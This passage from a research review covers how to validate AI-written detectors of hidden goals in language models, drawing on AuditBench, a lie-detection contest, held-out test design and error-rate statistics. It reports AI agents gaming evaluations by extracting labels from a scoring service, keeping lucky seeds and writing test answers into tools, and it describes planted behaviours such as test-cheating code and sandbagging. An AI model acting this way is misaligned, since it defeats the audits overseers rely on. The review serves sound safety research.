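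| Petri transcripts | The agent reads conversations that a separate auditing program held with the target | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool shifts the target's activations in a direction associated with honest answers | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box methods in which an auxiliary model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same methods succeeded in 34.5% to 35.0% of runs, no better than chat alone. The gain therefore came from the supply of prompts rather than from techniques such as prefilling an answer.

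The target's training affected the agent's success at least as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all set-ups, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, models that learned their behaviour from invented documents and learned to hide it through supervised fine-tuning. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, models that learned from example conversations and then went through KTO. On that group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

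The best tool's 58.0% success rate averages very different results. On document-trained models, text completion with generated prompts succeeded in 86.6% of runs after supervised fine-tuning and 82.6% after KTO. Since the four training groups are equally large, the rate for conversation-trained models must be about 31%. The gap makes sense because the document-trained models were trained to continue text, and Arcadia Alignment found that some of AuditBench's smaller models recite their documents unprompted. A developer who tested this tool only on document-trained models would conclude that it finds about five in six hidden behaviours.

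White-box tools followed a similar pattern. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models that had gone through KTO they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped with particular behaviours. For example, one model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs. When it saw autoencoder features for regulation and criticism of government, it asked about AI policy and succeeded in eight. With activation oracles, it succeeded in 14.

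Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Few investigators would think to pretend to work at Anthropic. But one tool made the target write the user's side of the conversation, and the target invented users who worked there. The agent then compared how the target treated staff of different laboratories. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, while no white-box tool helped.

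### When good evidence does not help

Running thousands of audits to test each change to a tool is too slow, so Sheshadri and colleagues also tested tools without the agent. In one test, a language model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether a tool's output would help an investigator who didn't know it. Some tools did well on this test but did not improve the agent's success rate. Hindsight may explain part of the difference, since a clue is easier to recognise for a judge that already knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues give three other explanations, based on what the agents did.

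Agents often used a tool poorly or ignored it. In two thirds of the runs where they could use plain text completion, they never did. When they could write the opening of the target's answer, they often chose words the target would probably have used anyway, which defeats the purpose. This explains why an automatic supply of prompts helped so much. A low score for a tool may also partly reflect Haiku's limits as an agent, and a more capable agent might get more out of the same tool.

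Tools also distracted agents from methods that would have worked. Agents that read the Petri transcripts questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents used their questions to follow up ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation, that had little to do with the planted behaviours. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. The transcripts did help agents detect deference to users who are wrong, which they found in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents without transcripts. But agents with transcripts found the concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for agents without them. Honesty steering was worse, because steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, which the agents then investigated.

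Even with the right evidence, an agent can fail to understand what it means. One model cheats on programming problems it cannot solve by writing code that returns the expected test results. The agent saw autoencoder features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which are about as close to this behavior as a feature could come, but it responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes more and more excited as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described this growing excitement, but the agents reported flattery.

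An AI-written detector should therefore not be judged only by the evidence it surfaces. A script that lists every hotel the assistant recommends surfaces the evidence about Larkspur, but somebody still has to notice the pattern. Researchers should test a detector together with the person or agent who will read its output.

### How the scoring changes the result

AuditBench allows the agent ten guesses and doesn't penalize wrong ones. Its instructions encourage the agent to submit nearly ten and to keep guesses it doubts. Suppose an agent reports that the holiday assistant flatters travellers, exaggerates sea views, avoids hostels, prefers Larkspur and does six other things. The judge records a success because Larkspur is on the list. The assistant's developers, however, would have ten suspicions to investigate and no reason to start with the correct one.

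If the agent had only one guess instead of ten, every success rate would be the same or lower, and the order of the tools might change. Ten guesses help a tool that suggests many vague possibilities more than one that points clearly to a single behaviour. To separate finding the behaviour from recognising it, researchers could have the agent rank its guesses, then report both how often the first is right and how often any of them is.

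Running several agents raises the same issue. If ten independent agents each have a 13% chance of finding the goal, at least one will find it about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87<sup>10</sup>). But the other nine reports may be wrong, and in a real audit there is no answer key to show which one is right. Anthropic's outer process had to combine its agents' findings without an answer key, so its 42% is closer to what a developer could expect in practice.

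A lenient judge can turn a loss into a win. In Anthropic's human game, the outside team got the model to rate its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10, and it might have won if naming sycophancy had been enough. It lost because Anthropic required teams to identify the cause, which was the goal of scoring highly with reward models, along with more than 90% of the biases. The strict rule seems right here, since someone who knows only that a model is sycophantic would probably try to make it flatter users less and leave the real goal in place.

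AuditBench instructs its judge to reject vague answers and accept only a guess that strongly implies the true behaviour. Language models may apply this standard unevenly, particularly when they can look for a match among ten guesses. A simple check would be to give the judge an agent's guesses about one model and the planted behaviour of another. Unless the two models happen to behave alike, any success the judge records is a coincidence or an error. People should also grade a sample of the reports without seeing the judge's verdicts.

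Real faults that nobody planted also complicate scoring, because an agent gets no credit in the game for reporting them. For example, the faulty KTO models made up user messages, a defect that an auditor of a real product should report.

A game could record such findings separately. Someone would have to check whether each reported fault reappears when the target gets the same prompt again, because language models occasionally produce odd answers by chance. Sheshadri and colleagues did this for the other unplanned behaviours in their transcripts, using about 17,000 new responses, and each appeared less than 1% of the time. Faults that reappear should not raise the score for planted goals, but they show that the detector can notice faults its testers did not plant.

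## Having an AI write the detector without seeing the test

Once an auditing game has a scoring rule, an AI can write a detector, run it on some model organisms and use the score to revise the code. It can repeat this hundreds of times in a few weeks. If the score rises, the detector may be getting better at finding hidden objectives, or the AI may just be learning what these organisms have in common.

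### How an author fits the test

Suppose the coding model develops its detector on 20 holiday assistants, ten of which secretly favour a hotel chain. If the coding model can read their conversations, it will probably write a script that counts hotel names, which would miss an assistant that steers travellers towards an airline. It could do this without intending to cheat, because counting hotel names is a good way to score well on these 20 assistants.

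Hiding the conversations and returning only a score makes this harder but does not prevent it. Suppose the score is the number of assistants, out of 20, that the detector classifies correctly. The author submits a list of guesses, then changes its guess about one assistant and submits again. If the score rises, the new guess is right; otherwise, the old one was. By repeating this, the author can work out all 20 answers in 20 submissions without examining any of the assistants.

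An author that never tries this can still benefit from luck. A detector that tosses a coin for each assistant has a 0.59% chance of getting at least 16 of the 20 right. If the author tries 290 such detectors and keeps the best, there is about an 82% chance that the best one gets at least 16 right (1 − 0.9941<sup>290</sup>). Real attempts resemble one another more than coin tosses do, which weakens the effect, but the best of many scores still tends to overstate the detector's accuracy.

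The remedy is to keep some *held-out organisms*, which the author never sees or gets scores on while developing the detector. A high score on these can't come from memorising the answers or from picking the luckiest of 290 attempts.

### A contest in lie detection

No well-known study has had an AI design a detector of hidden objectives without human direction. The nearest case is Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a contest held that July in which teams built programs to tell a model's lies from its honest statements. The organisers counted a statement as a lie if the model believed it to be false. They judged what a model believed by whether it gave consistent answers, including when nothing in the conversation pushed it to lie.

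EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, entered the contest with two researchers and many coding agents. In about a month, they produced and tested around 290 detector modules. The agents did much of the programming and ran many of the experiments, often in parallel. The researchers kept two separate lines of work to avoid settling on one idea too early, and submitted the better result to the leaderboard, where it became the leading score. This is the development loop described above, except that people chose the hypotheses and decided what to submit.

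Teams could submit as often as every 30 minutes. The leaderboard used two validation sets, Iris and Notus, with statements from three families of models that had between 27 and 120 billion parameters. Some of the models were fine-tuned to lie in a particular style, including one that claimed Somalia was a delicious type of pasta.

EleutherAI's black-box detector used a small language model as a judge. The judge first answered the user's question without seeing the target's reply. It then rewrote the reply as a list of factual claims and decided whether the reply was honest or deceptive. It decided twice, with the options in opposite order, to cancel out any bias towards the first option. The white-box version also showed the target its conversation, asked whether the final reply was honest, and measured how strongly the target leaned towards yes or no.

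The table gives the AUROC of both versions and of the strongest baseline of each kind, averaged over the three model families. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random lie above a random honest statement, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

| Detector | Access | Iris | Notus | Both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline language-model judge | Black-box | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
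| Baseline linear probe | White-box | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| EleutherAI | Black-box | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI | White-box | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

Notus is the more informative set because the baseline judge had nearly solved Iris before the contest began. On Notus, the baselines did little better than guessing, and EleutherAI's detectors did much better. On the last day, the team SAIN Groningen overtook EleutherAI's detectors on both leaderboards, scoring about 0.95 for black-box and 0.97 for white-box detection.

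These are all validation scores, which the teams had been using to choose their methods. EleutherAI itself noticed that two detectors near the top of the leaderboard could differ by only a few thousandths but behave very differently on a kind of deception that was new to both. The team therefore assembled its own collection of 28 datasets with 6,168 examples, including secret-keeping, sandbagging and concealment by agents.

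Linear probes were unreliable on this collection. EleutherAI had trained more than ten during the contest, and many did well on the development data before dropping to chance on the leaderboard. Afterwards, it ran five of them on the wider collection. Each worked very well on some datasets but reversed on at least one, giving lies lower scores than honest statements. A developer who had checked such a probe only on familiar data might have trusted it on the datasets where it was most wrong. EleutherAI's final entry used a single probe, and only for conversations that involved tools and contained no factual claims for the judge to check.

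The final placements, which were to depend on private test data, were still pending when EleutherAI published its account, and there does not seem to be an official final ranking yet. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a paper from November, uses the contest's held-out test sets to compare its own detector with the best white-box entry on each. It also points out a possible fault in the contest: because of a correction to the starter kit on 22 July, it is unclear whether the official white-box runs had loaded the fine-tuned parts of the Qwen models. If they had not, those detectors were reading the activations of an ordinary Qwen model while judging statements made by the fine-tuned one.

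Even a good result on the private test would not show that the detectors find hidden objectives. The contest's lies were mostly false statements about the world, such as the wrong capital of Wyoming, and a judge with the correct answer can flag them without any information about the target's goals. The Larkspur assistant, however, may say nothing false about any hotel. For example, it could recommend one by truthfully saying that it is on a quiet street near a tram stop.

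EleutherAI showed that a judge's general knowledge can help it detect lies. The team found 60 trivia questions that a Gemma model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired all 120 with the same reply, which claimed not to know the answer. The reply was a lie in the first 60 cases and honest in the others. The identical replies gave the judges no way to tell the cases apart, yet three judges reached AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. They seem to have guessed what Gemma knew from what they knew themselves. Whether one judge could answer the question correctly predicted the lies even better, at about 0.82. Judges can make such guesses about trivia because language models learn from much the same texts, but their own knowledge would not help them detect a preference for Larkspur, which they have no reason to share.

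### Gaming a score without seeing the answers

In the contest, people could stop an agent that was chasing the leaderboard in an unhelpful way. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), gave agents much more freedom. The task was to train a strong model using only the labels of a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. Wen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measured success as the performance gap recovered:

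(trained model − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

A result of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on the correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23 on a task where the model chooses the better chat answer. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

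The researchers had tried to make the test hard to game. They removed all the correct labels from the agents' workspace, and a remote service scored the agents' predictions. The agents gamed it all the same, in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was often the correct one and could ignore the weak teacher.
- On programming problems, it sorted the solutions by which language model had written them, then found which writers were more often right.
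- It also wrote and ran tests on the programs, which revealed whether they worked.
- Agents trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and built on it.
- They extracted correct labels from the scoring service by changing one prediction at a time, starting with the five they were least sure of.

Wen and colleagues allowed unlimited submissions, which made the problem worse. They found that a limit helped only when it was very tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any limit they considered practical, the agents chose their submissions more carefully but still used the same tricks. Changes to the environment led to new tricks.

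A test on different data did not always expose the shortcuts either. The mathematics test included problems from another source, and the programming test included harder problems from the same source. Methods that exploited patterns in the data still did well on both, presumably because the patterns held there too. Detectors could exploit patterns in a set of model organisms in the same way. If one laboratory supplied most of the organisms with hidden goals and another supplied most of the benign ones, a detector could score well by recognising which laboratory had trained a model. It would keep scoring well on new organisms from the same two laboratories.

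Some of the agents' ideas were sound, though. Wen and colleagues applied two that had worked on chat answers to mathematics and programming, without changing the methods. The best one worked on both, and the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, where the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

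In the later work on training faults out of small models, Chen and colleagues checked systematically for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score. The figure includes only cheating that the monitor caught, and Claude Opus 4.8 powered both the agents and the final review of suspicious cases. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

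Chen and colleagues used stricter safeguards than Wen and colleagues. The agents' instructions never mentioned the held-out benchmark, and the operating system blocked access to its data. Before each training run, the agent had to describe its method in a short paper that it couldn't change after seeing the result. Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and acknowledged that it could no longer serve as an untouched test of the one they chose. They therefore tested that method with Petri audits, which had played no part in the choice.

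Held-out tests also caught answers written into tools that agents had designed on their own. In *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026), coding agents invented methods for making predictions from tables of data. Each method had to print a description of itself that a language model could use to work out what the method would predict. The agents could see 43 tests of these descriptions, and the researchers withheld another 157. The researchers told the agents not to write test answers into a description without building a real model, but some descriptions contained them anyway. Those methods did well on the 43 visible tests and much worse on the other 157, while most of the other methods held up. These tools explain small prediction formulas and do not look for hidden goals, but they show that AI authors can write answers into a tool that is supposed to work them out.

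### How well agents study another model's internals

An AI that cannot game the test can only write a good white-box detector if it is good at running experiments on another model's activations and drawing the right conclusions. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent agents on this skill. Each agent received a concept, such as Portuguese text, and had to find the feature that best matched it in a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features. The agent could write its own test sentences and see which features they activated.

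Tan and colleagues compared the agents' choices with features that experts had chosen. The best agent scored 92.91 for how well its features separated texts about the concept from other texts, close to the experts' 98.92. The agents did much worse on whether adding a feature to the model's activations made the model produce the concept, where the best agent scored 31.47 and the experts 57.75. The third measure was how prominent the feature is among all the others. On the average of all three measures, the leading agent scored 65.82 and the experts 85.56.

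The agents often designed a good experiment but misread the results. Claude Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then chose a feature that was more active on the English (4.50) than on the Portuguese (3.81). On another task, it tested a supposed cat feature on phrases such as "Catalytic converter" and rejected it after finding that it responded to the letters. An agent this inconsistent could write a detector that is meant to find advertising but responds to the word "hotel". The agents in this study also knew which concept to look for, whereas an agent writing a hidden-objective detector usually would not.

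Some of an AI's apparent skill may come from remembering published answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and asked it to explain six circuits, which are groups of components inside a model that together perform a task. Human researchers had already published explanations of all six. The agent's answers matched these explanations fairly well, but overall no better than the answers the same model gave in one go from a fixed set of experimental results.

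One circuit completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about this circuit without giving it any experiments, it listed the published components and their exact positions in the network. During its analysis, Claude had not mentioned recognising the task. Most of its explanations did not use the published terms, and they contained mistakes, so they did not make it obvious that Claude remembered the published circuit.

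To test how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy hardly changed at first but fell sharply once more than about 70% of the mixture was scrambled. An agent that only recited the published answer would have been much less affected. The researchers concluded that memory alone could not explain the results, though it may have helped when less of the mixture was scrambled.

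Anthropic's auditing game and the AuditBench behaviours are public too, so an author model's training data may have included descriptions of them. Tan and colleagues switched off their agents' network access, which prevents an agent from looking up an answer but not from using one it learned in training. Researchers can ask an author model about a set of organisms before using them, but a blank answer is only weak evidence that the training data didn't cover them. Testing the detector on organisms that nobody has described in public is safer.

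Published answers can also be wrong. Experts had described one component in another circuit as attending to the previous word, but in a check on 150 ordinary texts, it gave most weight to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that disagreed with the experts' description would have lost marks even though it was right. Planted goals reduce this problem because the researchers chose the answer, provided they have confirmed that the model learned it.

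### Keeping the author away from the final test

The development organisms and the final ones should differ in both behaviour and training method. Suppose the coding model develops its detector on assistants that learned to favour hotel chains from invented documents. The final set could then include assistants that hide cancellation fees, some trained on documents and some on example conversations, along with assistants that learned the hotel preference from conversations. If the detector catches the fee-hiding assistants trained on documents but misses all the assistants trained on conversations, it has probably learned to recognise the traces of document training.

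Results on lie detectors suggest this would be a real risk. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four detectors on models whose instructions led them to lie, and all four did better on more capable models. On 13 models trained to lie, every detector based on activations or word probabilities did much worse. A judge that read the models' written reasoning still reached 0.82 balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it flagged and the share of honest statements it passed. Cooney and colleagues attribute part of this success to their method of confirming what the models believed, which favoured beliefs that showed up in written reasoning.

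It also helps to use a different base model in the final set. EleutherAI found that a Qwen model was good at judging its own conversations when told that another model had written them, but the same approach did not work for the Gemma and Nemotron models. A detector developed only on Qwen organisms could score well because of something that is true only of Qwen.

Another party should hold the final organisms and run the detector on them. The Aletheia's Quest organisers planned to do this with private datasets from nine independent teams. The detector should run without a network connection, so it can't send anything about the organisms back to its author. With white-box detectors, the holder should also confirm that the correct model has loaded, for instance by checking that it still shows its planted behaviour. Otherwise the detector might examine an unaltered model, as may have happened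 in the contest.

The AI writing the detector can receive any number of scores on the development organisms but should get none from the final set until its work is finished. If it sees a final score and revises the detector, those organisms have become development organisms, and the next version needs new ones, which take a lot of work to train and check. To reduce this work, developers can use an intermediate set to choose among a few finished detectors, as Chen and colleagues did with their held-out benchmark, and keep the final set for the winner.

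The holder should freeze the detector before the final run. *The Geometry of Lies* did this with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The frozen version has to include the prompts, the language models that the detector calls and the cutoff above which it reports a hidden objective. AUROC does not depend on the cutoff, so a detector can rank statements well and still misclassify many of them. On Iris, the baseline judge had an AUROC of 0.961 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.821. Someone who chose the cutoff after seeing the final results could hide this weakness.

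Researchers may have to depart from a frozen plan, and reporting the change lets readers decide how much weight to give the result. On one contest dataset, a check that *The Geometry of Lies* had registered in advance failed because the development examples seemed to come from the base model rather than the altered one. The paper accepted its reading of the altered model based on the test replies alone and listed this as a deviation.

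Somebody should also read the detector's code and run it. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' interpretability research in this way. In one case, an agent claimed in its write-up that it had strong support for its explanation of a circuit, but the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance, which is worse than random. A person who read only the write-up would have missed this. The Aletheia's Quest organisers disqualified an early leader because its detector used a stronger judge than the rules allowed, which nobody could have learned from its score alone.

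The reviewer of an AI-written detector should look for names and phrases from the development organisms, lists of suspected behaviours, and checks that respond to how a model was trained instead of what it does. The reviewer can also test the detector on organisms with irrelevant details changed. If it finds the Larkspur assistant but misses an otherwise identical one that favours a chain called Marlow, it depends on the name. The reviewer should be a person or a model from a different developer, since a copy of the author may overlook the same things. Reading the code also gives some chance of noticing deliberate sabotage. These checks are best done before the final run, while the author can still repair the detector without using up the held-out organisms.

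## What a pass rate proves: sample size, false alarms and a worked example

Suppose that in the final run, the holder of the held-out organisms runs the frozen detector on 14 models, each with a different planted goal, and the detector finds all 14. Its observed miss rate is zero, but its true miss rate may be higher. A detector that misses one goal in ten would still find all 14 about 23% of the time (0.9<sup>14</sup>).

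### From a perfect score to a bound

Call the true miss rate *m*. If the cases are independent, the chance of missing none of *n* goals is (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance shrinks as *m* grows, and the 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which it has fallen to 5%:

*m* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For 14 goals, the bound is about 19%. A detector with a higher miss rate than that would get a perfect score less than one time in 20. More cases lower the bound, but slowly:

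| Independent cases, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The same arithmetic gives the same number for ordinary safety tests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that a model must answer 299 prompts harmlessly before a tester can rule out a harm rate of 1% at this standard.

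A single miss among the 14 would raise the bound to about 30%. This figure comes from the Clopper-Pearson method, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes as exact, though often conservative. The more familiar standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), fails badly here. With a perfect score, *p* is 1 and the error is zero, which wrongly implies that 14 cases leave no uncertainty.

The holder also has to fix the number of organisms in advance. A developer who recalculates the bound after every organism, and stops when it looks good, has many chances to stop on a lucky result. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound on a related quantity, the chance that a system's next output fails in a way that testing has not yet revealed. That bound stays valid however often the developer checks it.

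### Why 56 models are not 56 cases

AuditBench offers 56 models, built from 14 behaviours with four versions of each. The formula multiplies (1 − *m*) by itself once per case, which is correct only if the results on different models are independent. Here they probably are not. A detector that recognises flattery in one version will probably recognise it in the other three, and a detector that cannot detect a preference for Russia will probably miss it in all four. The bound of about 5% that the formula gives for *n* = 56 is therefore too low. In the extreme case, where the four versions always give the same result, the 56 models contain only 14 independent cases and the bound is 19%.

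Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes the same mistake in ordinary benchmarks. One mathematics test has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 problems in several languages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points, while allowing for the repetition gave 1.62, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones would. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error that assumed independence was too small by a factor of three.

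Each version of a behaviour in AuditBench adds some information, because the best tool succeeded far more often on models trained on documents than on models trained on conversations. If results within a behaviour had a correlation of 0.5, the 56 models would count as roughly 22 independent cases, and the bound would be about 12.5%. But a perfect score gives no way to estimate the correlation, because every result is the same, so without other evidence the bound to report is 19%.

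Even 14 may be too high a sample size. All the main models share a base model and a fictional identity, so a detector could succeed on every one by exploiting something about Llama playing PRISM-4. Sheshadri and colleagues also used six of the behaviours to develop their tools. For a detector developed on the same six, only eight behaviours would be new, and a perfect score on those gives a bound of 31%. Repeated runs don't increase the sample size, because rerunning an agent on one model only shows how consistently it succeeds on that model. Sixteen runs on each of 56 models make 896 audits, but using 896 in the formula would give a misleadingly low bound of 0.3%.

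### False alarms

A detector that flags every model has a miss rate of zero, so researchers also have to count how often a detector flags benign models. In Kaur's illustrative example, one procedure catches 90% of unsafe models and flags 10% of safe ones, while another catches 90% and flags 85%. Five independent clean results from the second procedure are weaker evidence of safety than one clean result from the first.

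High false-alarm rates occur in practice. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a model's answers to probing questions and either described the model's hidden behaviour or concluded that it had none. With 50 answers from each AuditBench model and a prompt that forbade the model to deny having a goal, Claude identified the behaviour exactly in 62% of trials. With the same prompt, it attributed a hidden behaviour to untouched Llama in 92% of trials. Two milder prompts reduced this to about half.

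Claude usually attributed to the innocent model the goal of maximising user engagement, because Llama often makes up that goal when pressed to name one. A judge could disregard such vague goals, but then it might also dismiss a true report about the AuditBench model whose hidden goal is to make users attached to it.

Claude could at least answer that there was nothing to find. AuditBench's agent knows that its target has a planted behaviour, and its instructions tell it to keep looking even when it feels certain. It therefore never has to decide whether its evidence is good enough to accuse a model. Given a benign model and the same instructions, it would almost certainly return a list of accusations. An auditor who doesn't know whether a goal exists has to search just as well and also judge when to stop and report nothing, so success rates from the easier task do not apply to the harder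 one.

### Choosing the benign models

The benign models should have had the same kind of training as the organisms, as the matched copy of the holiday assistant did. According to Taylor and colleagues, benign models and sandbaggers in the sandbagging game shared odd habits, so the blue team could not win merely by detecting fine-tuning.

Prasanna and colleagues needed a control of this kind because their method involved further training. They trained ordinary Llama on the answers of AuditBench models, and the resulting students admitted the hidden behaviour more readily than the originals. To check that the training did not itself produce confessions, they repeated it with answers from a model that had no planted behaviour. Claude flagged this benign student as having a hidden behaviour in 82% of trials, slightly less often than it flagged untouched Llama, so the false alarms probably came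 from the prompt rather than the extra training.

The control was still useful. For two of the 14 behaviours, the benign student's highest confession rate was 16.5%, compared with 9% and 6.5% for Llama before training. Part of that rise may be chance, since the researchers took the highest of 35 measurements. The students with those behaviours confessed in at least 97% of their answers, so the conclusion stands, but comparison with the control could have ruled out a weaker result.

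Setting the detector's cutoff also requires benign models. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, a forum post about probes for deception, points out that a high score means little without knowing how benign models score. According to the post, this will probably be difficult in practice, because models trained in different ways differ in the length, style or language of their answers, which can shift the scores.

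*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) proves how many benign controls are needed to set a cutoff with a given false-alarm rate. The proof concerns detectors of AI-written text, but the argument also applies to testing models. Suppose a developer scores 19 benign models and flags a new model only if it scores higher than all of them. If the new model is also benign and interchangeable with the others, it has at most a one in 20 chance of scoring highest, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. With fewer than 19 controls, this method can't flag any model and still guarantee a rate of 5% or less.

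A detector that runs twelve independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would flag 46% of benign models at least once. Dividing a single 5% allowance equally among the checks raises the minimum number of controls from 19 to 239. Nineteen are still enough if the developer fixes the sequence of checks beforehand and scores every benign model by its most suspicious result.

These guarantees hold only if the benign models are interchangeable with the model under audit. A copy of Llama with a short extra round of training is a poor stand-in for a production model trained for months, so a 5% false-alarm rate measured on the copy may not hold for the production model. Measuring the false-alarm rate also takes many models. If a detector raised no false alarms on three benign models, the number in the final sandbagging game, the formula used for misses would still give an upper bound of 63%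 on the rate. Taylor and colleagues say their ten organisms, including those in a practice game, were too few for any statistical guarantee.

### What silence from the detector is worth

Suppose a developer runs the detector on the coding model that wrote it, and the detector finds no hidden goal. How likely is it that the model has one anyway? All the numbers here are invented. Before the test, the developer puts the probability at 10%. The detector misses 20% of models with hidden goals, which is close to the upper bound from 14 cases without a miss, and wrongly flags 5% of models without them.

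Imagine 1,000 such models. A hundred have a hidden goal, and the detector is silent about 20 of them. The other 900 have none, and it is silent about 855. Of the 875 models it passes, 20 have a hidden goal, or about 2.3%. In general, with a prior probability *p*, a miss rate *m* and a false-alarm rate *f*:

P(hidden goal, given silence) = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

An alarm is less conclusive than the low false-alarm rate suggests. The detector flags 80 models with a hidden goal and 45 without, so 64% of its alarms are correct. If only 1% of models had a hidden goal, that share would fall to about 14%. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured this effect with one detector on three datasets. In two, at least 82% of cases were genuine and at least 91% of alarms were correct. In the third, 10.5% of cases were genuine and only 18.3% of alarms were correct. No alarm can be false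 on AuditBench, because every model in it has a planted behaviour.

The 2.3% figure depends on the detector missing the coding model's goal no more often than it misses planted ones. But the detector may be unable to detect this kind of goal at all, just as a script that counts hotel names can't detect an assistant that flatters every hotel equally. If *b* is the probability that the detector can't detect this kind of goal, the overall miss rate is *b* + (1 − *b*)*m*, which replaces *m* in the formula.

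| Chance of blindness (invented) | Miss rate on planted goals (invented) | Overall miss rate | Probability of a hidden goal after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 20% | 44% | 4.9% |
| 30% | 0% | 30% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 20% | 28% | 3.2% |
| 100% | any | 100% | 10.5% |

If there is a 30% chance that the detector is blind, the probability that an unflagged model has the goal is 4.9%, about twice the earlier figure. Perfecting the detector on planted goals lowers this only to 3.4%, and further planted tests cannot lower it below that. Cutting the chance of blindness to 10% lowers it slightly more, even if the detector still misses a fifth of planted goals. The last row is higher than the original 10% because a blind detector flags no models that have the goal but still flags 5% of those without it, so the absence of a flag is very weak evidence that a model has the goal.

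Researchers can measure the miss rate on planted goals, and more independent cases make the measurement more precise. The other error rate, the 30%, is a judgement about whether those cases resemble the one that matters. Kaur lists a large enough sample and a sample that represents real use as separate requirements of a safety test. Li and colleagues at first assume that test cases come from the same distribution as real use, and they can relax this assumption where the difference between the two is known. But nobody knows the distribution of goals that ordinary training produces, and AuditBench's 14 behaviours were chosen rather than drawn from it.

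To lower the 30%, researchers would need cases that nobody planted. The most direct case would be a hidden objective that arose in ordinary training and that somebody confirmed by other means, without the detector's author learning of it. It would also help to test models whose developers set up only the incentives and let training produce whatever goal it did. For the coding model, researchers could plant goals in copies of it and see whether its own detector finds them.

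Each such case could change the estimate substantially in either direction. If the detector correctly named a goal of this kind, it could not be blind to that goal, though it might still be blind to others. If it missed the goal, the chance that it is blind would rise from 30% to about 68% (0.30 / 0.44).

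## Whether success on planted goals carries over to goals nobody planted

Researchers have no collection of models with confirmed hidden goals that nobody planted, so they cannot directly measure how often a detector misses such goals. Instead, they have studied how planting a goal changes a model and tried detection tools on behaviour that nobody intended. Much of this work suggests that planted goals are unusually easy to find, even in models that training has not damaged.

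### The traces that narrow training leaves

Researchers usually plant a goal by briefly training a finished model on texts that all concern the goal, a method called narrow fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that this also changes how the model processes texts on unrelated subjects (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*).

Their method is essentially the activation check that Wang and colleagues later used on their medical organisms. For each position *j* among the first five tokens of 10,000 web passages, it averages the change that the training made to the activations in a middle layer:

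*d<sub>j</sub>* = average over all passages of (*h<sub>j</sub>*(after) − *h<sub>j</sub>*(before))

The passages have no common subject, so *d* mostly contains whatever the training added regardless of the text. The researchers can translate *d* into words. They can also add a multiple of *d* to the model's activations while the model answers an unrelated request, which exaggerates the effect of the training. One of the test models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. Its *d* translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added it while the model was writing a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the output included a "cozy cat coffee".

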